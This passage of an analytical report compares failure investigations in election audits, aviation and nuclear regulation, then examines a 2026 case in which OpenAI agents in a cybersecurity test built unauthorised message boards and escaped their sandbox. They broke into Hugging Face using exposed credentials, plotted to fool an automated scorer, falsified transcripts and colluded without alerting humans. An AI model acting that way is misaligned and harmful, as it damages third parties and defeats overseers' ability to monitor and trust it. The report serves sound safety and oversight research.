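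The secretary of state's office had run its own folding test and found no effect. Hursti and colleagues report that the test used only a few ballots, and that they could not tell how officials had folded them or whether the test had covered both directions. Six months of storage under the weight of other ballots had also changed the evidence. When the team rescanned the ballots in May 2021, the machine totals were closer to the hand count than they had been in November. An investigator who relied on that rescan would have underestimated the fault.

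The audit found problems outside the original complaint. Folds in the ballots had also made the scanners miss votes in the contest for governor, where the hand count found 93 more votes for the two main candidates than the scanners had counted. White powder from the printing process had built up inside the scanners, and cleaning one reduced its errors in a repeat test from 54 to 35. The investigators also found three apparently accepted ballots that were still in their envelopes and had not been counted.

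To look for the same fault elsewhere, the team used a simple indicator, the rate of blank or rejected votes. In Windham, this rate for state representative was 19.3% on the scanner that handled most absentee ballots and 14.5% to 16.0% on the others. Two other towns that used one scanner for most of their absentee ballots showed no such difference, and recounts in nine other contests around the state revealed no similar discrepancy. The investigators concluded that folds had not caused a massive miscount across New Hampshire, but that they could have affected the outcome of some contest. The evidence supports little more than that, since 197 towns and wards used voting machines and many of the records that the team wanted were sealed in with the ballots.

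### Monmouth County, New Jersey

In Windham a losing candidate asked for the recount, but in Monmouth County the discovery came from a public records request. Jim Bean, a former councilman in the town of Belmar, requested the results of the November 2022 election "out of curiosity", according to New Jersey 101.5, a local news outlet. He found a discrepancy of 311 votes in the mayoral race. Many ballots in several towns appeared to have been counted twice, and officials blamed an election software problem that affected four towns.

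The county's software should have caught results that staff loaded twice, but an incomplete installation had left that check out. Double counting is also harder to notice than the error in Antrim. If a computer counts all of a district's ballots twice, each candidate's share in that district stays the same, so the result looks plausible. Comparing the number of votes with the number of voters would reveal the error, but software independence guarantees only that this evidence exists, not that anyone will check it.

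New Jersey's attorney general and the head of its civil rights division ordered an investigation and put Peter Harvey, a former attorney general, in charge. Harvey (2023) says his assignment covered how the county had recorded, tabulated, reported and certified the votes, and whether anyone had broken the state's civil rights law. The division also asked him to propose statewide reforms. He could therefore examine both the software and the procedures that had failed to catch the wrong result. Those procedures could also miss other faults that produce plausible totals.

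### Risk-limiting audits

Officials can use paper ballots to look for wrong outcomes without waiting for a complaint. In a risk-limiting audit, they examine randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that a full hand count would confirm the reported winner, or until they have examined every ballot. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) calls this an "intelligent" recount.

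The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. *Auditing Elections*, a set of course notes, gives the example of a 5% limit, under which a wrong outcome has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count. The chance that an outcome which passes the audit is right also depends on how likely it was to be wrong before the audit, so it is not necessarily 95%.

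One method uses a running score that starts at 1. Suppose the reported result of a two-candidate contest is 60% to 40%. For each ballot drawn, the auditor multiplies the score by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 if the ballot is for the reported winner and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 if it is for the loser. With a risk limit of 5%, the audit can stop when the score reaches 1/0.05 = 20. If the first 150 ballots split 90 to 60, the score is 1.2^90 × 0.8^60, or about 20.5, so officials can stop there regardless of how many ballots voters cast.

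Suppose the contest was really a tie. Each draw is then equally likely to multiply the score by 1.2 or by 0.8, so on average the score stays at 1. A score that starts at 1, never falls below zero and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the reported winner lost, the chance is even smaller. Close contests need many more ballots. At 51% to 49%, a sample that matched the reported result would need about 15,000 ballots.

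This is a good stopping rule because officials set it before they see any ballots and know the risk of stopping too early. It requires no theory about what might have gone wrong. Hursti and colleagues recommend such audits for all elections partly because the audits can catch errors that change an outcome, whatever the cause. The audits depend on the paper records being complete and unaltered, which officials have to check separately.

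A risk-limiting audit tests the outcome and does not look for a cause, so it can miss any fault too small to change who won. If a scanner gives the winner 100 of the loser's votes, turning a true result of 5,900 to 4,100 into 6,000 to 4,000, the right candidate still wins and the audit should confirm it. A sample of 150 ballots would contain one or two of the misread ones on average, but the auditor would not notice them because the method above does not compare individual ballots with the machine's records.

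Michigan's statewide audit in January 2021 affirmed the outcome of the presidential election, but Antrim's smaller errors remained in its official results. In Windham, the margin for the last seat was so small that an audit would almost certainly have become a full hand count, which would have exposed the discrepancy. With a wider margin, officials could have confirmed all four winners without learning about the folds.

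### What carries over to AI

Investigators of AI systems can use many of these methods. To test whether an open internet connection caused an agent's break-ins, they could recreate the wrong setting in a sealed copy of the environment, run the agent many times, and then repeat the runs with the correct setting. They would need to compare failure rates, as the Windham team did, because an agent may behave differently each time. They can also closely read a random sample of the transcripts that their search has cleared.

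Ramsland's mistakes would be easy to repeat with AI transcripts. In a cybersecurity exercise, the agent is supposed to attack something, so its transcript will contain stolen passwords and successful intrusions even when nothing has gone wrong. An investigator who counts alarming lines without working out which machine the agent was attacking will report many failures that never happened.

Risk-limiting audits are less suited to investigating AI systems. A few misread ballots may not change who won an election, but one break-in at a real company is a failure however well the agent behaved in every other run. In its first search, Anthropic found six such runs among 141,006, and a random sample of 150 runs would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them.

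The biggest difference is that most AI outputs have nothing like a paper ballot. A ballot exists before the scanner reads it, and anyone who looks at it can usually see the right answer. When a model gives advice or decides how to pursue a task, there is often no earlier record of what it should have done, and two careful reviewers may disagree about it. A transcript is more like a scanner's tape than a ballot because it comes from the developer's own system, and it is only as reliable as the software that wrote it and how well it has been protected since.

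For an AI agent, the nearest equivalents to printed tapes are records that other organisations keep for their own reasons, such as the server logs of a company the agent attacked, or a public registry's list of the systems that downloaded a malicious package. An investigator can compare these with the developer's transcripts, as Halderman compared computer records with printed tapes. But these outside records exist only if the agent reached somebody else's computer. If it destroyed files inside the developer's own test environment, there may be none.

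## How aviation and nuclear investigators extend a finding to other equipment

Halderman thought Antrim's error was probably rare, but he had data from only one county. Aviation and nuclear regulators can collect data more widely because they can require airlines and plant operators to inspect equipment elsewhere. These inspections work best when a mechanic can see the fault. Some of the faults found in the Boeing 737 MAX were harder to detect, and these are more like the faults of an AI model.

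### How air accident investigations work

The rules for investigating air accidents are in ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. Setting liability aside, as Anthropic's blameless review also does, lets investigators concentrate on which other aircraft have the same problem.

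The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. Its investigators have a right to examine the wreckage, the flight recorders and other relevant records. The countries that designed and built the aircraft can take part, and a country whose citizens died can send an expert. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, this expert may visit the scene and see the facts that the lead country releases.

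In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. It is independent of the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so it can criticise the FAA as well as the manufacturer. It can't order changes, but it sends recommendations to regulators, manufacturers and others, and it can issue urgent ones before it has determined the cause.

Regulators can also order inspections before anyone knows what caused a failure. In September 2017 an engine on an Airbus A380 broke up over Greenland, and within two weeks the FAA ordered inspections of other engines of the same type. According to a column in Communications of the ACM that argues for similar investigation boards for computer systems, it took two years to find the missing parts under the ice and another year to publish the cause, a type of failure that nobody had expected in that titanium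 alloy. Early inspections like these can catch visible damage, but they may miss a defect that nobody knows to look for.

### The party system

The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. To handle this workload, it lets other organisations join an investigation as "parties". The FAA is a party by law. The NTSB chooses the others for their technical knowledge, and they often include the manufacturer and the airline.

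The parties work under the NTSB's investigator-in-charge and only help establish the facts. NTSB rules bar lawyers and representatives of insurers or claimants from taking part. The NTSB's own staff write the draft report, and its five board members vote on the probable cause.

Manufacturers help to investigate their own failures, which creates a conflict of interest. *INTEGRITY IN GOVERNMENT?* (2016), a post on an air-crash litigation blog, argues that manufacturers expecting lawsuits steer investigators away from faulty components, and that the NTSB virtually always blames the pilot as a result. The door-plug accident below shows that the second claim is exaggerated. Keeping manufacturers out of the analysis only partly solves the problem, because their engineers can still influence it by failing to mention an awkward test result.

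The NTSB's reply, explained in its 2024 guidance, is that it needs expertise it may not have itself. The people who designed an aircraft know it best. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* set out to strengthen the party system, along with the NTSB's own training and engineering facilities, although the blog cites it as an indictment of that system. Replacing the parties would take many more staff. Arnolt Center's *Fly By*, an investigative article that questions the NTSB's independence, counts fewer than 100 investigative staff for more than 1,200 aviation events a year.

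The system is defensible if the investigator controls the evidence and the parties have different interests. An airline has a reason to point out a design fault that the manufacturer would prefer to ignore. When an AI developer investigates its own model, no participant has such a competing interest unless the developer invites an outsider.

### What a nuclear plant has to show

The NRC rates problems at nuclear plants green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing safety significance. A single white finding leads to a supplemental inspection under procedure 95001. Davies (2026), in *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors*, reports that five of the country's 95 reactors were in the category that requires this inspection.

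The plant's operator investigates first and tells the NRC when it is ready. It has to explain what caused the problem, how long it existed and why nobody caught it earlier. It also has to establish how far the defect extends into the rest of the plant (the extent of condition) and how far its root cause does (the extent of cause).

Inspectors then challenge selected parts of this work. They don't have to repeat the investigation, but they must do more than confirm that the operator has done one. The NRC estimates 16 to 40 hours for a single white issue, which is enough to test the operator's reasoning but not to search a whole plant. For plants with more serious problems, the NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 3 (Degraded Performance) Inputs* (procedure 95002, 2021) requires inspectors to assess the extent of condition and extent of cause independently.

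If the operator's answer is inadequate, the inspectors can record a "significant weakness", which prevents them from completing the inspection. The NRC can then suspend the inspection until the operator corrects the problem, or expand it and have inspectors gather the missing information themselves. The inspection procedure creates no legal duties, so the NRC can't penalise an operator merely for failing to meet it. But the plant stays under closer oversight until it passes, even if the performance figure that triggered the inspection has returned to normal.

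Inspectors can still accept an inadequate review. After an illegal shipment of radioactive waste from the Columbia nuclear plant in Washington state, an NRC employee filed a formal dissent about the follow-up inspection. NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) upheld the complaint that inspectors had accepted too narrow a review of the extent of condition. The panel could not understand why the inspectors had found the operator's review appropriate when their own inspection report discussed inadequate procedures, inaccurate survey records and poor management of filters.

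### Two faults at V.C. Summer

The V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina has diesel generators to power its safety equipment if outside electricity fails. In 2003 a fuel pipe on one of them ruptured. The operator blamed how someone had handled the pipe, and replaced a part. In August 2014 staff found a hairline crack on the other side of the same engine and attributed it to the work in 2003. Three months later a pipe on the second diesel cracked. More parts cracked in 2020, and in November 2022 a crack that opened during a test disabled the first diesel.

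NRC's *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station* (2023) criticises the operator for treating each crack as "broke/fix". The operator had enough information to see that the threaded connections were vulnerable to damage during maintenance, but it kept replacing parts and watching for leaks. Watching for leaks was a poor way to find other damaged pipes, because they could take years to crack open.

The long gaps between failures were also misleading, because the diesels rarely ran for more than 100 hours a year. The 11 years between the first two cracks amounted to at most about 1,100 hours of running, or 46 days. An investigator of an AI system should likewise count the runs between failures, since two failures a year apart may be only a few runs apart if the model rarely did that kind of task.

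The NRC rated the finding white (low to moderate safety significance) in 2023, after first proposing the more serious yellow. Twenty years after the first rupture, the NRC's *Event Notification Report for December 21, 2023* noted that another plant, Farley, had a similar fuel system and might be affected.

In 2025 Summer had a different problem, with a steam-driven pump that supplies emergency cooling water. The device that shuts the pump down if it spins too fast was worn, and the pump tripped during a routine test. NRC's *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Plant* (2026) traces this to the pump's overhaul instructions, which did not tell workers to inspect or refurbish the device. Nobody had refurbished it since 2006.

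This time the operator searched more widely. It looked first at the same equipment in the same use, then at the same equipment in other uses, then at other equipment in the same use, and finally at other equipment in other uses.

| Where the operator looked | Extent of condition: worn shutdown devices | Extent of cause: missing maintenance instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Same equipment, same use | No others, because the plant has one such pump with one device | No further problems |
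| Same equipment, other use | No others | The overhaul instructions also left out other parts of the pump |
| Similar equipment, same use | No others | No problems in the instructions for shutdown devices on the diesels and main feedwater pumps |
| Similar equipment, other use | Checked the devices on the diesels and main feedwater pumps for wear | Possible gaps in the maintenance of parts in other important equipment |

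Searching for the cause was more productive than searching for other worn devices. The operator opened a separate investigation into the neglected pump parts and planned to review the maintenance of other safety systems. For less critical systems, it planned to start with a sample and enlarge the sample if more problems turned up. This is a sensible compromise because it sets out in advance what would widen the search.

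The operator had missed a good chance to find the fault in March 2025, when the pump shut down unexpectedly during a test after maintenance. Staff gave the event too low a priority, so nobody investigated it properly. The operator has since decided to tell staff to judge a fault by the equipment's condition, even if it was out of service at the time. An AI developer could make the same mistake by dismissing an agent's bad behaviour because it happened only in a test.

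The inspectors accepted the operator's analysis and closed the finding, but noted that the operator's planned instructions lacked a consistent way to measure one critical part. The plant remained under closer oversight because of another white finding. By then the operator had also replied to the NRC about a valve linkage on the same pump.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor caused a software function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft after the second crash, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. By then, Boeing and its regulators had found several problems unrelated to MCAS.

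One problem was in the flight control computer. In June 2019 FAA pilots used a simulator to test what would happen if its processor malfunctioned. In one scenario the stabiliser moved without a command, and at least one pilot could not regain control quickly enough. The malfunction was very unlikely and had not caused either crash. But it could have a similar effect, and Boeing redesigned the software to make the aircraft's two flight control computers check each other.

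Boeing found another fault in the 737 MAX's wiring after the FAA asked it in late 2019 to recheck its safety assessments, using new assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond to an emergency. Some wires ran so close together that a short circuit could move the stabiliser. Boeing argued that older 737s had similar wiring and had flown for years without such an accident. That record was reassuring, but it could not rule out a fault that rare, and the FAA made Boeing separate the wires on the MAX.

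During maintenance in early 2020, Boeing also found debris in the fuel tanks of new aircraft in storage, and it then inspected the rest of the stored aircraft. The debris was a manufacturing problem with no link to the crashes, and twenty months of close attention would probably reveal something wrong with any airliner, so this finding is weaker evidence that the same cause had produced several defects.

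In 2017, Boeing engineers found that the warning for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on aircraft without an optional display. Boeing planned to fix this in a later software update and did not tell the FAA until after the first crash. Investigators could have learned of the fault by asking the right engineers, without a simulator test.

In September 2019, before either country had published its final report on the crashes, the NTSB recommended that Boeing re-examine the assumptions about pilots behind its design. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise and correct an unwanted stabiliser movement quickly, but had not tested this with all the other alarms that a failed sensor could set off. The NTSB also wanted manufacturers of other US-certified airliners to check for the same mistake. This is a search for extent of cause, because those aircraft had no MCAS but might have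 relied on the same assumption.

A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities examined how the FAA had approved the MAX. It found that nobody had properly assessed MCAS as a complete function, partly because information about it was scattered across documents. Testing the aircraft could reveal a dangerous function, but not why the FAA had missed it.

### The door-plug accident

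The next major 737 MAX accident, in January 2024, was much easier to investigate. A panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening for an emergency exit that some airlines don't need. The next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same type of plug.

Mechanics could inspect each plug by opening it. Alaska and United Airlines soon reported loose bolts or other hardware on some of their aircraft. The FAA approved a detailed inspection that every grounded aircraft had to pass before flying again. It also advised airlines to check the 737-900ER, an older model with the same plug design.

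The NTSB found that the four bolts meant to hold the Alaska door plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug to allow repairs to nearby rivets and had not recorded the removal. Checking bolts on other aircraft could show whether their door plugs were safe, but not whether workers had removed and badly refitted some other part without recording it. The FAA therefore also audited Boeing's production and stopped the company from increasing its output of the MAX.

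The NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. According to Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?*, the agency also cited the FAA's "ineffective compliance enforcement surveillance" as a contributing factor.

### Applying the same steps to AI

Aviation and nuclear investigators tend to contain the danger first, then inspect identical equipment, then similar equipment, and finally examine the process that let the fault through. The steps often overlap, but this order makes sense because grounding an aircraft takes a day, while auditing a factory takes weeks.

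Containment is fairly easy to apply to AI. A developer can withdraw a version or cut off an agent's internet access, much as airlines restored earlier software on many Airbus jets in November 2025. Inspecting identical equipment also works if the fault is in the harness. An engineer can check every test environment for an open internet connection, as a mechanic checks aircraft for missing bolts.

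This is much harder if the fault is in the model. Every copy of a version contains the same numbers, so if one copy has the fault, they all do, and engineers would learn nothing new by checking a second. They also can't yet reliably find a fault by reading those numbers, so they have to look at how the model behaves in different situations, by reading old transcripts or running new tests.

The flight-computer problem on the MAX is a closer comparison to AI systems than the door plug. The computers were working as designed, so inspecting the aircraft would not have revealed the problem. The FAA found it by simulating a malfunction. But the FAA's pilots knew which computer they were testing and which parts of the aircraft it controlled. Anthropic did not have this kind of knowledge about its models when it looked for the source of their biased reasoning.

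Similarity between AI models is also difficult to judge. V.C. Summer's staff could list every pump with a similar shutdown device. Two AI models may share training data or methods, but investigators can't tell which of these matter if they don't know what caused the fault. They should therefore test a model before excluding it from the search because its training was different.

Questioning the process probably carries over best to AI, since an investigator can find out who checked the test environments or read the transcripts without knowing where in the model a fault lies. Confirming a repair to a model is harder. A mechanic can see that all four bolts are in place and has little reason to worry that fitting them has loosened something else. But retraining a model can change behaviour unrelated to the fault, so investigators may have to repeat tests that the old version passed.

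## The outside investigation at OpenAI and what lay beyond its scope

In July and August 2026 OpenAI let three outside researchers study its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but it set the period and the questions they could examine. OpenAI has since disclosed related failures outside those limits, and volunteers have found others by searching the web.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve hidden data called a flag. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

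Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the specified weakness could not lead to the flag. On 8 July agents stuck on such tasks began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service, which became an unauthorised message board. They also got onto the internet and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account, adds that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved.

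Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and a day later the staff connected the agents to the break-in. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July.

### Access and terms

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the outside investigation. The researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July, spent six days at its offices over three visits, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers there. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' full chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the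 board.

METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Many transcripts were too long for three people to read in the time available, so the investigators had AI models do most of the reading. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had restricted access to the model after the incident, so the investigators could not run it. This prevented them from restarting it from points in old transcripts, as Anthropic did with its own research model. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request the data they wanted.

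OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR negotiated wording to mark the gaps and states at the front of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to its conclusions. That statement is valuable because readers have no other way to judge the redactions. One marked gap concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model. Anyone trying to work out which other models might share its faults would need that information. OpenAI also limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts from chains of thought, although METR's private report contained more than 100.

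METR also acknowledges that informal pressure influenced some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, because it knew that its handling of this case might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders. It still stands by its conclusions.

### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the board, agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They did not simply submit the flags, because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

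OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score. An investigator who assumed the agents were stealing answers would have looked for related failures only where there were answers to steal.

Agents often acknowledged in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task. Yet a scan of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some agents falsified small parts of their own transcripts, which makes those records less reliable as evidence.

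### How a fuller set of transcripts changed the findings

On their first visit the investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200, along with a full copy of the message board late on the final day. In their first draft they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how OpenAI had put the set together or what was missing from it. On 3 August they proposed a much broader set. OpenAI replied that assembling it would take substantial extra time and chose to continue with the existing material. METR had said it would accept this if it could describe the limitation.

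On the second visit, in early August, the investigators estimated how much activity was missing from the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators matched only three of these to an agent. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI then repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

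OpenAI's selection of these transcripts was also biased towards agents that took steps the company already knew about. Its staff had searched for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face or of the weaknesses the agents had used. For the third visit, OpenAI instead supplied the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's location, which brought the total to about 1,300. When the investigators repeated their test with another 100 messages, they found the exact action behind 93 and an agent that had probably written six more.

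After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. The extra transcripts brought nearly all the authors and readers into the set, so the investigators could follow the large joint projects to trick the scorer and work out the order of events. They learned that a recurring term, which they had taken for a phase of some project, was the name of an agent that had coordinated hundreds of others. They also learned that agents had falsified parts of transcripts, which an earlier scan for deception had missed. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that their understanding of what had happened, and of what the agents were collectively trying to do, "shifted greatly" on this last visit.

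Other investigators should copy this test, because it used one record to estimate how much of another was missing. But the sample came from the message board, so it could reveal only missing agents that had posted there, however many messages the investigators checked.

### What the scope left out

The agreement covered seven questions about the attack:

- which models took part;
- what instructions they had;
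- what they did, in order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they hid their actions;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the nature of the test contributed.

OpenAI added the last question and set the period, 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the internal service that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. METR could not check whether a model had gained that access earlier, because that question was also out of scope.

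The investigators saw only one transcript from the first 11 of the 18 days and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps. A summary by Greenblatt (2026) and an article by Fortune (2026) both give the period as 7 to 13 July, which differs from the agreement but fairly describes what the investigators could examine.

The terms of METR's investigation excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs. METR could not examine whether the agents had hacked other targets, unless this was a step towards Hugging Face, or whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern of similar incidents. METR had included that broader question in an earlier post about how to investigate AI misbehaviour. Because the terms excluded it, METR could not use its access to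 OpenAI's transcripts to search for related failures.

The narrow scope had practical reasons. Three people with six days could barely cover one week of the agents' activity, and OpenAI was still working out what had happened. If METR had taken on three months of activity with the same resources, it would probably have understood the attack less well. The lack of time justified postponing the broader question to a second stage, but the agreement did not provide for one.

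The investigators came across a strong lead, which METR mentions in a footnote. Several OpenAI researchers told them that the models involved had tended to create various improvised message boards since at least May. An investigator free to pursue this could have asked for the transcripts of training and test runs since then and searched them for other places where agents left messages, including public websites.

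### What surfaced outside the scope

OpenAI disclosed several of the excluded events in the technical report it published on the same day as METR's. On 12 May an agent in training left a note on the internal service asking others for a missing file. By 26 May agents were using the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the message board and the disallowed internet access, but the leaders handling the July security response did not know how significant this was.

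OpenAI's staff had two more chances to stop the agents before the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the internal service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had overloaded the service, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The company took the service offline, made repairs and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

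Agents in training used exposed Hugging Face credentials on 13 and 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack. OpenAI has no evidence that the activity on 26 May was connected to the break-in that Hugging Face disclosed. It is still a related failure, because agents again used other people's credentials on the same platform without permission.

The agents' activity continued after the period METR examined. They gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. On 19 July, a different internal model in a separate test used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain control of the internal service. METR attributed the Hugging Face attack to two models, which may well be correct, but an investigator who checked only those two would have missed this third one. OpenAI's staff also had trouble keeping track of model versions. By 23 July they had reported shutting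 down all work with the research model's family, but they later found another checkpoint in use and shut it down on 29 July.

Outsiders found the next case while searching the internet in late August for signs of unauthorised agent behaviour. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd told Reuters that they had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, a press article, describes posts in which agents shared test answers and discussed how to get around their restrictions. The posts carried 3,700 different names that agents had given themselves, though an agent can use more than one name. The researchers acknowledge that they do not fully know what the agents did.

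A timeline by the software developer and blogger Willison dates the first posts on the wiki to 24 May and the last to 1 and 2 July, with about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. A human moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and removed them as spam. Like the blown fuses on the Therac-20, they were visible for weeks to someone who had no reason to suspect the cause. The wiki kept a history of the edits, so the researchers could study them without access to OpenAI.

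It is less clear what OpenAI knew. Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board* cites Reuters' sources as saying that the company had known about the wiki for weeks without disclosing it. Willison notes that the agents' activity fell to zero on 22 June, "presumably because OpenAI shut them down". If so, somebody at the company might have known about the wiki before the attack on Hugging Face. But METR found that a large share of the agents on the internal message board stopped at the same moment on 12 July, a week before OpenAI discovered what they were doing, and METR could not explain why. A sudden stop is therefore weak evidence that anyone had noticed the agents.

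An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the activity on the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. The company also denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*.

The report's subject is only a partly convincing explanation for the wiki's omission. OpenAI's technical report included some events that the company considered unconnected to the attack, such as the use of Hugging Face credentials in May and the break-in to its own infrastructure. It included the break-in expressly to give a more complete account. If OpenAI already knew about the wiki, it could have included it for the same reason.

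Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that outside researchers had identified 12 more websites. By then, OpenAI had acknowledged that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had targeted other sites less seriously, but it had published details only of the main attack. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a continuing hunt in which Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German AI researcher, was involved within hours of the wiki report. Axios treats the origin of the agents on the wiki as an inference, calling them "believed to be OpenAI's". People who have only the public posts can show that agents used a site, but they need the developer's transcripts to confirm whose agents they were.

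| Activity | When it happened | Who noticed it, and when | How well established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board and internet access during training | From May | An internal OpenAI team, late May | OpenAI confirmed it in August |
| Use of exposed Hugging Face credentials during training | 13 and 26 May | OpenAI, date not published | OpenAI confirmed it in August and has no evidence linking the 26 May activity to the July break-in |
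| Break-in to OpenAI's research cluster | By 19 July | OpenAI, after an alert on 19 July | OpenAI confirmed it in August |
| Posts on the German wiki | 24 May to 2 July | Outside researchers, late August; Reuters' sources say OpenAI knew weeks before publication | The posts are public; OpenAI says they were unrelated to Hugging Face |
| Activity on 12 more websites | Not established | Outside researchers, by 9 September | Outside researchers attribute it to OpenAI's agents |

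### Two judgements of the arrangement

METR calls the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigation of AI misbehaviour. It praises OpenAI for bringing in researchers while the facts were still emerging, sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and answering questions at a busy time. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, though the agreement covered only one two-day visit. Without this access, outsiders would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of what happened on the message board.

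Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for inviting the investigators but consider the arrangement inadequate. They object that OpenAI decided who would investigate and what they would see, even though it had financial and institutional interests at stake. They add that three people had six days to examine an enormous amount of material, and that the fuller data arrived late. According to Fortune (2026), after the wiki report, Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress and whether this proved the need for mandatory rules.

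METR and its critics agree on more than this suggests. Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the public should not have to depend on companies to volunteer access or data, and METR itself set out most of the limitations its critics cite. The investigators showed independence in analysing the evidence by testing whether OpenAI's transcripts were complete and publishing the poor result, but they did not choose their subject independently. OpenAI also chose its own investigators, which a manufacturer does not do in an NTSB investigation.

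### Letting the investigated party draw the boundary

OpenAI could have set the investigation's scope in good faith and still excluded related failures. A company can only base the scope on what its decision-makers know, and the OpenAI team that saw the message board in May had not made its importance clear to the people who responded in July. Outsiders who accept the company's scope may therefore miss failures that its decision-makers don't know about.

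METR had some influence within the investigation's scope. Its second draft warned that most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts, and OpenAI then collected a much fuller set. An NRC inspector could have declined to close the inspection, but METR could only tell readers what it lacked. The warning worked because the missing activity made the findings less certain. OpenAI had less reason to widen the scope, since METR could answer all seven questions without looking at May or the rest of the internet.

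A wider scope might not have led METR to the wiki. Its investigators were short of time, and the people who found the posts had no access to OpenAI. But the terms prevented METR from following up on what OpenAI's researchers had told it about other message boards.

The agreement could have defined the investigation's scope by behaviour, to cover any time the agents communicated without permission or accessed the internet when they should not have. This would have included the events in training, those of 19 July, and the wiki if the agents there were OpenAI's. The investigators could still have studied the Hugging Face attack first. OpenAI could have given them a dated list of every similar event it knew of, to be published with the report. When the wiki came to light in September, anyone could then have checked whether it was on the list.

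## Preserving and checking the evidence

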